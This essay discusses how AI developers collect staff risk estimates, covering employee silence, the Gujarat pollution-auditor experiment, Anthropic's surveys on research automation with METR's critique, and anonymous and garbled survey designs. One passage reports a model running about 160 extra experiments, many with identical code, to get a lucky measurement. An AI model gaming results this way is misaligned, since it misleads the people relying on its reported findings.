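Some people who fear the consequences of a high estimate give no estimate. Researchers who study organisations use the term "employee silence" for staff withholding concerns from people who could act on them.

According to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (early 2024), Gladstone AI, which wrote a report on AI risks for the US State Department, spoke with more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One employee said their lab was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Others worried about containment and security. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, said many of those who shared concerns expected to lose their influence over later decisions if they blew the whistle publicly. He also said the people who follow the risks most closely are often the most worried.

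This is close to the reasoning of Morris's good adviser, who gives up honesty now to keep influence later. The interviews are limited evidence about release estimates. Gladstone did not name the employees or say which company each worked for, worried employees may have been more willing to talk, and going to the press is a much bigger step than writing "8%" on an internal form. The interviews do show that some staff have told outsiders about concerns they hesitated to make public.

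Skipped questions can distort a survey's results even if every answer is honest. Suppose 70 employees put a risk at 2% and 30 put it at 10%, for an average of 4.4%. If half of those at 10% skip the question, the average falls to 3.4%. A company should therefore report how many people declined to answer, and treat a low response rate from the team closest to the tests as a reason to investigate.

### Reasons to overstate the risk

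Some incentives push estimates upwards. A finding of serious danger can bring a safety team more staff, more computing power and more say in the release decision. Its members may believe that the company would be safer if they had more influence, which makes it easier for them to justify a high figure.

Fear of blame can also distort risk estimates. An evaluator who clears a model that later causes a disaster may face an inquiry, while one who raises a false alarm may face only irritated colleagues. If missing a disaster would be 50 times as bad for the evaluator as raising a false alarm, they do best to raise the alarm whenever they believe the risk is above 1 in 51, or about 2%. That may be a sensible threshold for precautions. But if the evaluator reports "high risk" at both 2% and 40%, leaders cannot tell whether the risk calls for precautions or an emergency response.

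Prestige matters too, especially for questions about capability. Engineers who have spent a year building a model may like to hear that it is powerful enough to be dangerous, and so may investors. An employee who owns shares might therefore overstate how much a model speeds up research, since that makes the company look valuable, but understate the chance that it causes an accident, since a high estimate could delay a product. Anthropic told investors in its November 2026 prospectus that it had met the research threshold, which shows that a high capability rating can be commercially useful as well as inconvenient.

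Upward and downward distortions cancel out only by chance. If safety staff add two points to their estimates and product staff subtract three, the average of an evenly split group is half a point too low. With four safety staff for every product employee, the average is one point too high. A change in who answers can look like a change in the model's risk.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best field evidence that changing the stakes can change the reports comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there with high pollution potential had to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that an audit typically cost about 24,000 rupees ($480), less than the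 estimated cost of taking the required samples, and that some auditors were apparently not measuring at all.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers left 240 plants under the old system and randomly assigned 233 to a new one with four changes:

- The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, so the plant could not shop for a lenient one.
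- A central pool paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

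Near the end, the colleges made unannounced visits to plants under the old system too, so that the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, while the back-checks found that 59% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where the back-checks found 19%. One would expect this cluster from people who shade their reports just enough to avoid a known threshold. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit.

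The new system reduced such false reports by about 80%, but auditors still placed 39% of plants just below the particle limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

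The experiment cannot show how much each change contributed, because every plant in the new system got all of them. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and some probably depend on others. A flat fee would do little if plants could still choose lenient auditors, and higher pay without checks might raise auditors' income without making their reports more accurate. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus may have helped. But the researchers did not randomise the bonus, so this estimate assumes that nothing else changed for those plants then.

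An AI developer could copy a version of each change, with limits.

| Change in Gujarat | What a developer could do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of auditor | Draw each model's evaluators by lot from a qualified group | All of them may still work for the developer |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Pay evaluators in cash from a budget that product managers do not control | Shares they already own, and jobs that depend on the company |
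| Surprise checks on 20% of readings | Have outsiders repeat a random fifth of the tests and gradings | Nobody can take a second reading of the chance of a catastrophe |
| Bonus for accuracy | Reward agreement with the repeated results | The bonus covers only questions that someone can check soon |

The surprise checks look easiest to reproduce for claims about what a model can do. If a specialist gives a model's biology advice 1 out of 4, an independent specialist can grade the same advice without seeing the first score. The company could then investigate any large gap between the scores, though a gap would not prove dishonesty, since specialists can sincerely disagree.

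Gujarat is a weaker guide to the final judgement about release. The main problem there was strategic distortion, since auditors could have measured the pollution accurately but often chose not to report the true level. An evaluator who puts the chance of a disaster at 2% may be honest and still badly wrong, and nobody can check that estimate with a second measurement, as engineering colleges could in Gujarat by visiting a fortnight later.

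## How question wording and follow-up shape the answers

A company may be unable to check a risk estimate against a second measurement, but it can choose how to ask for the estimate. The wording of the question, the answer options and the company's reaction to an inconvenient answer can all change the result, even if no employee means to mislead. Anthropic's staff surveys on automating AI research show how this can happen. The company published results for three models in a row, and an outside reviewer saw the questions from one survey.

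### Three surveys, November 2025 to April 2026

Until early 2026, Anthropic's research threshold was a model that could do the whole job of one of its entry-level researchers working remotely. Its automated tests could almost no longer rule this out. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 0.604 on a set of research tasks where only a score below 0.6 would have ruled it out. Anthropic therefore also surveyed 18 technical staff, recruited mainly from the 30 heaviest users of its programming tool, Claude Code. They spent more than two hours testing the model on their own research tasks, took notes, estimated how much it sped them up, and answered whether it could completely automate a junior researcher.

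Anthropic would count the survey as ruling out the threshold if fewer than half of the participants said "yes" and the median estimate of the productivity boost was below threefold. None of the 18 believed that Opus 4.5 had crossed the threshold, although two called it a near-complete replacement for an entry-level researcher, with significant caveats. The median estimate was twofold, but the mean was 3.2-fold, so the model would have failed the second test if Anthropic had chosen the mean.

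Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, objected that the criterion was far too lenient. Eight of the 18 could have answered "yes" without breaching it. He argued that if even a quarter of staff thought a model could automate the job, that would be strong evidence of a substantial chance that it could.

A calculation with invented figures supports him. Suppose a company puts the chance that its model is past the threshold at 10%, and each participant has a 40% chance of saying "yes" if the model is past it and a 5% chance if it isn't. Four "yes" answers out of 18 would raise the company's estimate from 10% to 42%, and five would raise it to 90%. Both results would comfortably meet the criterion. The calculation assumes that participants make mistakes independently, so five "yes" answers would count for less if one impressive demonstration had misled several people. Still, the right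 cutoff depends on how often staff say "yes" to a model that can't do the job, and there is no reason to expect that to be half the time.

Greenblatt nevertheless agreed that Opus 4.5 was very likely below the threshold, mostly because of evidence outside the survey, such as the performance of earlier models. He wanted Anthropic to publish the exact questions, give staff more than a week or two with the model before asking them, and lower the share of "yes" answers it would tolerate.

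The survey mattered more for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 because most of the automated tests were saturated. Anthropic wrote that its decision rested primarily on the answers of 16 staff. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. It explained that heavy users of a model may have work that is unusually easy to automate, but people with little experience of it can hardly have an informed opinion. Anthropic set no criterion in advance, though it expected a model past the threshold to get many "yes" answers across most kinds of work.

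Participants judged whether Opus 4.6 could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software that supplies a model with instructions, memory and access to other programs). Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not chosen "unlikely". Several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. In its summary of the results, Anthropic counted 0 of 16 participants as believing the model could become such a replacement.

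That count was wrong by at least one answer. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that one of the five never directly said the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this participant "was clearly answering something different". METR proposed a more accurate summary: one participant did not directly answer the question, and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

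In April, 18 staff answered a survey about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it was already a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of becoming one after three months of work on its scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that a clarifying conversation would lower these numbers, as it had for the previous model, but did not hold one this time.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
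|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18, mainly heavy users | 16, from a wider range of roles | 18, selection not stated |
| First answers | 2 "near-complete" replacement | 2 already, 3 likely within three months | 1 already, 4 at 50% within three months |
| Follow-up | None reported | The 5 higher answers | None |
| Criterion | Under half "yes", median boost under threefold | None | None stated |
| Headline result | 0 of 18 | 0 of 16 | 1 of 18, plus 4 at 50% |

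Similar shares of respondents expressed concern in their first answers in February (five of 16, or 31%) and April (five of 18, or 28%). The headline count rose from zero to five mostly because Anthropic followed up with respondents in February but not in April. The comparison is rough, because the two groups were different and Anthropic did not print either questionnaire in its system cards.

By April, the survey no longer matched the threshold either. Anthropic's new policy set the threshold at a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers or double the pace of AI progress, but the survey was still about replacing entry-level staff. A "no" is good evidence that a model falls short of the first criterion, because a model that can't replace a junior researcher can't replace the whole research staff. It is weaker evidence about the second, because a model with narrower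 skills might speed up research without replacing anyone, though Anthropic considered that unlikely by default.

Anthropic based its decision about Mythos Preview mainly on daily use of the model, which its Responsible Scaling Officer judged by talking with employees and observing their work. It admitted that the basis for this judgement was hard to explain to outsiders, and published examples of the model's failures to illustrate it. In one, the model ran about 160 extra experiments, many with identical code, to get a lucky measurement. Readers can examine such examples more easily than a tally of opinions. But Anthropic found them by searching internal reports of problems, so they do not show how often the model did the work well.

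In July, Anthropic judged in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that the model was not close to replacing the company's researchers and engineers and did not cross the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The card's evidence is under headings for capability trends, internal measures of acceleration and automated tasks, but there is no heading for a staff survey.

Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers events up to July 15 (thezvi, *Anthropic Risk Report*), again addressed the speed of research. Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026). It kept its risk rating for automated research at "low", though with noticeably less conviction (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

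A question about research speed is closer to the current threshold than one about replacing junior staff, but answering it still requires judgement, because nobody can observe how fast the same research would have gone without AI. Readers also may not learn how much staff disagreed about a rating. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* mentions that the decision to raise one risk level "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

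### METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey

Anthropic also relied on the Opus 4.6 survey in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research in any field was very low. It gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the five follow-up conversations, but kept the right to veto publication of METR's review. In May, METR published the original review and an updated version that allowed for corrections it expected Anthropic to make, and advised readers to use the original.

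METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on its own tests of the model and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports that it had automated any dangerous field of research, rather than on the survey. It would probably have disagreed if it had judged from the original Risk Report alone. The survey's answer may therefore have been right even though the survey was weak evidence for it.

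The table lists the criticisms of the survey in both versions of the review. A "significant" issue adds real uncertainty to a claim, and a "minor" one is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

| Criticism | Severity | Proposed or expected remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)" | Significant | Add an option such as "<1%", or accept any percentage |
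| Staff may judge AI's effects on their work poorly | Significant | Report other evidence too, such as spending on research |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | Significant | Correct the count |
| The title, opening and table label favoured low answers | Minor | Use neutral wording |
| Only 16 people answered | Minor | Ask more people, and report how long each had used the model |
| Anthropic followed up only the higher answers | Minor | None specified |
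| The Risk Report omitted the word "modest" from the question | Minor | Restore the word |

An employee who saw a 1% chance that Opus 4.6 could become a replacement within three months had to choose the same lowest option as one who saw a 45% chance. Anthropic could have reported "0 of 16" whether all 16 believed 1% or all 16 believed 45%. A company would presumably take precautions well before it thought danger more likely than not, so the form could not distinguish between the beliefs that mattered most for the decision.

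The wide answer range also makes strategic distortion easier. An employee who believes the chance is 45% and wants the model released can choose the most reassuring range without lying. If the form asked for a number, they would have to write 45% or knowingly misreport. An employee who believes the chance is 55% has to misstate their belief by only a few points to reach the same range.

A finer response scale won't help if staff have a large conflict of interest. In the cheap-talk model, staff with a big enough bias convey only two or three distinct messages, however many options the form offers. But a form with few options discards information even from completely honest employees, and giving them more options does no harm.

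Anthropic called the questionnaire the "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey". ASL-4 (AI Safety Level 4) was its name for a stricter set of safeguards. Participants read in the opening line that the survey was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". The most important question was in a table about abilities of an entry-level researcher "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

METR did not think it inappropriate to mention the survey's purpose, but found it plausible that the title and opening made staff somewhat more likely to give answers that would rule out ASL-4. In the two-stage model, the wording could anchor an employee's belief by presenting limited ability as the normal view, or it could affect what they report by reminding them of the release decision just before they answer.

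The opening line is fairly easy to defend. It mentions ruling the threshold in as well as out, most staff could guess the survey's purpose anyway, and people may take more care over a survey if they know it matters. The table label is harder to defend because it presupposes an answer. An employee who expects to see those abilities within three months has to contradict the form before giving an estimate.

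METR did not measure how much the framing changed the answers. A company could do so by randomly giving half of its participants a neutral version, but it would need far more than 16 people. Suppose 30% say "yes" to the neutral version and 15% to the original. With 50 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points, so a 15-point gap could still be chance. With 200 in each group, the standard error is about 4 points, and the same gap would be unlikely to be chance. Removing the slanted wording would be easier than measuring its effect.

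If the 16 participants had been a random sample of technical staff, a true result of 0 of 16 would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of all technical staff saying "yes". The first answers, in which 5 of 16 said "yes", would be compatible with 11% to 59%. Asking more people would narrow these ranges but would not correct the bias from a slanted question.

Experience with the model matters as well as numbers. METR doubted such self-reports because of its earlier experiments on programmers' productivity. It was especially sceptical that staff who had spent little time with the model could judge the most it might achieve with better tools. Someone who has tried a model for two hours has not seen it manage a project lasting several weeks, so even their honest answer about such a project is a guess based on shorter tasks.

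Participants considered only "modest" improvements to tools and scaffolding, but Anthropic omitted that word when describing the question in the Risk Report. An employee might think that the model could replace a junior researcher only if engineers rebuilt much of the company's software around it. That employee would correctly answer "unlikely", but a reader of the Risk Report would think they had ruled out replacement even after a major rebuild.

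**Replacement and acceleration.** METR also questioned how reassuring a correct "no" would be. Models might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while humans still chose the research direction. Every participant could then truthfully say that the model could not replace a researcher, even as AI progress sped up enormously. METR thought Anthropic was probably right to assume that AI research was a good early indicator for automation in other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this.

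### Asking again only those who said "yes"

METR rated the selective follow-up a minor issue. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five employees, though it had seen only summaries of what they said. But selective follow-up can distort a survey even without pressure.

Suppose a company asks 100 staff whether a model could replace a junior researcher. Thirty believe "yes" and 70 believe "no", but a tenth of each group misread the question and give the opposite of the answer they believe. The company records 34 "yes" answers, 7 of them mistaken, and 66 "no" answers, 3 of them mistaken.

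The company now re-asks the 34 who said "yes", and this time everyone understands the question. The 7 who misread it switch to "no", which leaves 27. It doesn't re-ask the 3 people who believe "yes" but answered "no", so the final count is too low, even though every conversation was honest and corrected only real mistakes.

If a third of the 27 change their answers because they sense which answer the company would prefer, only 18 are left. The company started with 34, four more than the true number, and ended up 12 below it after trying to correct the errors.

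| What the company does | "Yes" answers recorded |
|---|---|
| Counts the first answers | 34 |
| Re-asks only those who said "yes" | 27 |
| Re-asks only those who said "yes", and a third of the believers give way | 18 |
| Re-asks everyone, with no pressure | 30 |

There is good reason to check alarming answers. If only 2 of the 100 believed "yes", the same error rate would produce about 12 "yes" answers, roughly ten of them mistakes. A company that acted on all 12 would badly overestimate its staff's concern. Anthropic also had a specific reason for doubt, since several of the five gave answers that were hard to reconcile.

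If the five higher answers came from misreading the question, some of the eleven lower ones may have too. If one person in ten misread the question and nobody believed "yes", the chance of five or more "yes" answers from 16 people would be about 2%. Either some of the five meant what they first said, or the question was unusually easy to misread. If it was easy to misread, some of the eleven who answered "unlikely" may have had a harder threshold in mind, such as replacing an experienced researcher.

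The lower answers could have been inconsistent too. Participants in the same survey told Anthropic that Opus 4.6 sometimes completed a week-long entry-level task in less than a day with some human help. If someone who had seen this also answered "unlikely", it would have been worth asking what they thought the model still lacked. Their explanation might have been convincing, but only the five who gave higher answers were asked for one.

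A company can correct both kinds of mistake without re-asking everyone. In the example, it could re-ask all 34 people who said "yes" and a random third (22) of the 66 who said "no". On average, that third would include one of the 3 hidden believers, and multiplying that count by three would bring the estimate back to 30. With so few hidden believers, there is a 29% chance that the sample includes none, so a company that can spare the time should re-ask everyone.

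When a company re-asks staff about their answers, an interviewer who starts with "What did you imagine the model doing?" gives less of a hint that a different answer is wanted than one who starts with "Did you really mean that?" The same interviewer should use the same script for high and low answers, and should not be someone who would gain from the release. The company should also publish the first and revised answers side by side. Anthropic did so in the Opus 4.6 system card, which let outsiders see that the five higher answers had existed.

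### A rewritten question

METR recommended wording the question neutrally and either offering a much lower minimum answer or letting respondents enter any percentage. The question below takes the second approach and replaces the vague terms with definitions.

> We are assessing what this model can do. We have no expected answer, and high and low estimates are equally useful to us. Think of the projects that entry-level researchers on your team completed in the past three months. Suppose five engineers spend the next three months improving the model's tools and scaffolding, without retraining it. What is the probability that the model could then complete at least nine in ten such projects to the standard you expect of those researchers, with no more supervision than they receive and at no greater cost? Write any number from 0% to 100%, including decimals. If you have no basis for an estimate,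 write "cannot judge". In one or two sentences, describe what you imagined the model doing.

"Five engineers" and "three months" replace "modest", and "nine in ten projects" replaces "drop-in". Another company might reasonably ask about 95% of projects or allow ten engineers. Whatever numbers it chooses, two employees who give different answers will at least disagree about the same thing. A second question should ask for the same probability for the model as it is now, so that nobody confuses present ability with a forecast.

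Letting employees write any percentage distinguishes someone who believes 1% from someone who believes 45%, but people often write 50% when they mean "I don't know". The four who gave Mythos Preview a 50% chance may have meant that the evidence was evenly balanced or that they had no idea. The "cannot judge" option helps separate the two. The form should also ask how many days each person has used the model and the length of the largest task they gave it, because an estimate of 2% is more informative from someone who has supervised the model through a three-week project.

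The question still covers only the replacement of junior staff. A company whose threshold is a doubling in the pace of AI progress needs another question that defines progress and gives a starting date for the comparison. Most employees see only their own team's work, so the company might put that question to the few people who see results from across the company, and ask everyone else only about tasks they know.

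Before it sends the form, the company should write down how it will respond to different results. For example, it could commit to further tests if a quarter of participants give an estimate above 20%. This would keep it from deciding, after seeing the answers, that a quarter is too few to matter.

The last request on the form can replace much of a follow-up conversation. An employee who writes "90%" and describes a model that fixes small bugs has misunderstood the threshold, as has one who writes "1%" because the model could not run the whole research department. The company can find both mistakes by reading every description before it contacts anyone.

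## Anonymous and deliberately noisy surveys

An employee who fears the consequences of a high estimate still has a reason to lower it, however well the company words its question. The company can reduce that fear by hiding who gave which answer. In a confidential survey, somebody knows who gave each answer but promises not to reveal it, whereas in an anonymous survey nobody can link an answer to a person.

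A confidential survey protects employees from managers and colleagues as long as the person holding the names keeps them secret. It does not protect employees from that person, a leak or a court order. Because the names are kept, the company can ask follow-up questions, give specialists' estimates more weight and check later whose estimates were good. An anonymous survey protects employees better, but the company can no longer do these things.

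Anthropic went back to the five people who had given the higher answers in its February 2026 survey of 16 staff, so the survey was not anonymous. It is unclear whether any AI developer collects risk estimates anonymously or deliberately adds noise to them, because the published safety frameworks don't settle the question and a company could run such a survey without announcing it.

### How 16 people lose their anonymity

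Leaving names off a form may not make it anonymous. Suppose the form asks which of four teams an employee works in and whether they are junior or senior, which makes eight combinations. If 16 people fall into these at random, about two will be alone in their combination. If the form also asks how long they have used the model and offers three answers, there are 24 combinations, and about eight of the 16 will be alone. A manager who knows the staff could identify those eight.

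Written comments can also help identify who wrote them, because a colleague may recognise someone's favourite phrases or an experiment that only one team ran. Asking respondents what they imagined the model doing therefore makes them easier to identify, even though it also makes their estimates easier to interpret.

A rare opinion can identify someone without any other detail. If one engineer has argued for months that the model can replace researchers, colleagues will attribute the only high answer to him, even if somebody else gave it. Managers can also identify people by elimination. If 15 of 16 respondents mention that they answered "unlikely", everyone will know that the sixteenth gave the one "already" in the results.

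Outsiders can sometimes identify respondents too. In *Differentially Private Survey Research* (2024), political scientists re-identified people in survey data about a referendum on whether to define life as beginning at conception.

### Ballots in a transparent bag

People may also doubt that an anonymous survey really is anonymous. In *Unbiased and Accurate*, Crépon, Elsayed and Gazeaud (2025) tested a method that lets respondents see that their answers are anonymous. They asked 8,385 people in Egypt whether they planned to migrate to Europe without official papers. Each person wrote an answer on an unsigned sheet, folded it and mixed it with the other sheets in a transparent bag.

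The same people also answered the question aloud and took part in a list experiment, in which respondents say only how many statements on a list are true for them. Only some of the lists include the sensitive statement, so the difference between the average counts gives the share of people for whom it is true. The list experiment found more people planning to migrate than the spoken question did, and the ballots closely matched the list experiment. The ballots were also far more precise, able to detect an effect of 0.12 standard deviations compared with 0.42 for the list experiment.

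An AI developer could cheaply use paper ballots with a printed scale on which staff could mark any percentage. But an answer could still identify the one person known for a rare opinion.

### Randomised response

A survey can also record names but add randomness, so that an answer doesn't reveal for certain what the employee believes. Stanley Warner proposed the oldest method of this kind in *Randomized Response* (1965). Suppose a company wants to know what share of its staff believe that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Each employee privately draws one of two statements, with a 70% chance of "I believe the model has crossed the threshold" and a 30% chance of "I do not believe the model has crossed the threshold". The employee answers "true" or "false" without revealing which statement they drew.

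If s is the share of staff who believe the model has crossed the threshold, and p is the chance of drawing the direct statement, the share who answer "true" is

λ = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − s)

Solving for s gives Warner's estimator:

estimated s = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

If 20% of staff believe the model has crossed the threshold, 38% will answer "true", and (0.38 − 0.30) / 0.40 recovers the 20%. A manager who learns that a particular employee answered "true" can infer only a 37% chance (0.14 / 0.38) that the employee believes the threshold has been crossed.

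The cost is precision. With n respondents, the variance of the estimate is

λ(1 − λ) / (n(2p − 1)²)

The standard error is therefore about 30 percentage points for 16 people and 6 for 400. If people answered a direct question honestly, the standard errors would be 10 and 2 points, so randomised response needs about nine times as many people to be equally precise. With 16 people, an estimate of 20% would be useless because its standard error is larger than the estimate.

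The method also depends on people following the instructions. An employee who thinks the model is below the threshold and draws the opposite statement should answer "true", but because that looks like a warning, they may answer "false" to be safe. If half of the people in that position do so, only 26% of staff answer "true", and the formula gives an impossible estimate of −10%. If all of them do so, every "true" comes from someone who believes the model has crossed the threshold, and the method no longer protects the people who give that answer. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites other researchers' findings that respondents often ignore such instructions and give the least sensitive answer.

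### Hard garbling

Hard garbling takes the random step out of the respondent's hands. Employees answer "yes" or "no", and software automatically records a random share q of the "no" answers as "yes". It leaves every "yes" unchanged. The recorded share of "yes" answers is then

λ = s + q(1 − s)

and the estimator is

estimated s = (λ − q) / (1 − q)

Suppose the true share of "yes" answers, s, is 20%, and the software has a 20% chance, q, of recording a "no" as a "yes". It then records 36% of staff as saying "yes", and (0.36 − 0.20) / 0.80 recovers the true 20%. The variance of this estimate is λ(1 − λ) / (n(1 − q)²), where λ is the share recorded as "yes" and n is the number of people surveyed. The standard error is therefore about 15 percentage points for 16 people and 3 for 400.

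| Method | Error with 16 people | Error with 400 people | Chance that a recorded "yes" or "true" reflects the person's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question, honest answers | 0.10 | 0.02 | 100% |
| Hard garbling, q = 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 56% |
| Randomised response, p = 0.7 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 37% |

At these settings, hard garbling is more precise than randomised response but hides each person less well. Hard garbling protects people better when few of them say "yes". If only 2% of staff think the model has crossed the threshold, a recorded "yes" has a 9% chance of being the person's real answer.

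Sixteen people are still too few for a reliable answer. If nobody said "yes", the software would still have a one-in-five chance of recording five or more "yes" answers. In Anthropic's February survey, five people gave higher first answers. If five people said "yes", the software would record about seven on average, but about a third of the time it would record only five or six, which noise alone could plausibly produce.

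A company can reduce the noise by fixing the number of automatic "yes" answers in advance. The documentation for safely-report, a reporting application that uses garbling, calls this block garbling. With a garbling probability of 40%, the software changes exactly two of every five responses to "yes", unless they already were. In a survey of 400 staff where 20% would answer "yes" without garbling and the garbling probability is 20%, fixing the number reduces the error due to garbling from 2.2 to 1.0 percentage points. But Boudreau and colleagues warn that this gives respondents less protection if the records leak.

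### Why certain noise protects better than a promise

Even if a company keeps its promise of secrecy, its response to a warning can reveal that someone gave one. *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2018) models a potential whistleblower, a misbehaving agent and a principal who decides whether to intervene. The agent can threaten to retaliate if the principal intervenes. If the principal intervenes only after a complaint, the agent can infer from an intervention that the whistleblower spoke, so a principal who reacts too strongly to complaints stops receiving them.

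If a company ordered extra tests only when its one biology specialist gave a high estimate, a product manager who saw the tests would know the specialist had given one. If the company also ordered them for one in five models chosen at random, the manager could infer much less from them. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest responding mildly at first and adding noise until people are willing to speak. The company can then respond more strongly while keeping the noise the same.

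Boudreau and colleagues give a condition for when someone will speak. In simplified notation, a person with something to report says "yes" if

B + (1 − q)(G − L·K) ≥ 0

B is the employee's satisfaction from speaking up, G is the good they think a recorded "yes" will do, L is the chance of a leak, and K is the harm they would suffer after one. K grows with how strongly others suspect that the employee really said "yes". The factor (1 − q) accounts for the chance that the software records a "yes" even if the employee says "no", so saying "no" is no longer completely safe.

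Suppose B is 1, G is 2, L is 0.5, and K is 10 times the suspicion. With a direct question, a leaked "yes" leaves no doubt, so K is 10. The total is 1 + (2 − 5), or −2, so the person keeps quiet. With 20% garbling, and a fifth of staff saying "yes", the suspicion falls to 56% and the total rises to about 0.4, so they speak. With only 1% garbling, the suspicion is still 96% and the total is about −1.8, so they keep quiet.

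Chassang and Zehnder (2019), in *Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, tested the theory in laboratory experiments. They had predicted that hard garbling would improve reporting and that randomised response would do no better than a direct question, since frightened people would ignore the instructions. Hard garbling did beat the direct question, but randomised response worked much better than expected. False accusations also caused a small, persistent bias in the estimates. When participants could learn from other people's experience, they came to behave as the theory predicted. Chassang and Zehnder concluded that organisations cannot rely on randomised response for systematic use, so an AI developer has reason to avoid it if the same staff will be surveyed about every new model.

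### The garment workers of Bangladesh

Boudreau and colleagues ran the first test of hard garbling outside a laboratory. They worked with a clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh that had more than 25,000 employees and wanted to know how its supervisors treated them. Harassment is a long-running problem in the country's garment industry, and workers there have little legal recourse.

The researchers drew workers from 112 production teams at two plants. An independent research institute tried to recruit 3,578 of them by phone and surveyed 2,245, or 63%. It could not reach most of the others. Interviewers asked workers whether their line supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. Workers knew that senior managers would receive only overall results.

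The experiment randomly varied three things, producing nine groups. Interviewers either asked directly or used hard garbling, in which the software recorded two of every ten responses as "yes" whatever the worker answered. Some interviewers first built rapport by chatting about family and hobbies, either briefly or at length. Some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor, so that a leaked answer would be harder to trace.

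| | Team asked, no rapport | Team asked, short rapport | Team asked, long rapport | Team not asked, no rapport | Team not asked, short rapport |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 412 | 190 | 188 | 197 | 189 |
| Hard garbling | 416 | 188 | 195 | none | 270 |

The researchers later dropped 101 interviews by one interviewer who had not followed the data-entry procedure, and another interview because the worker was under 18. That left 2,143 interviews. The next table shows reports in the group that got the direct question, no rapport-building and a question about their team, alongside the estimated effect of garbling.

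| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase from garbling | Increase among women | Increase among men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 2.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 4.1 points | 6.0 points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 3.7 points | 9.2 points |

Garbling raised reports of threats by about 45% and nearly quadrupled reports of physical and of sexual harassment, though the three increases were almost the same in percentage points. The difference between men and women was statistically clear only for threats. Neither building rapport nor leaving out the team had a clear effect of its own.

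The noisy records could still show patterns within teams. Boudreau and colleagues estimated that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment. Of those teams, only 8% had two or more, so a manager who waited for a second complaint would miss most cases. An AI developer that acted only when two evaluators gave a warning could similarly miss a danger that only one specialist could see.

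Confusion does not seem to explain the results. About 9% of workers in the garbled groups got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong. Even with all of those workers' answers counted as "no", the increases were 3.6 to 3.8 points. Garbling also did not affect answers to a later sensitive question that interviewers asked everyone directly.

A harder problem is that only the garbling script included a statement that the system made it safe to report an issue. That reassurance may have encouraged some workers to report, whatever they thought of the random mechanism. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger trial planned to test this. The 5,377 workers would receive reassurances that were as similar as possible and be randomly assigned to a direct question, 1% garbling or 20% garbling. They would also be asked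 about fatal accidents, and the researchers could compare their answers with newspaper reports to see whether garbling produces false "yes" answers. The registry entry of the same name (Boudreau et al., 2026) lists March 31, 2026 as the trial's end date but had no results when it was last updated in January.

The direct-question groups show the limits of promising confidentiality. An outside institute interviewed these workers and strongly assured them that their answers were confidential, yet few reported physical or sexual harassment. More workers reported it when the recording method itself let them plausibly deny their answers.

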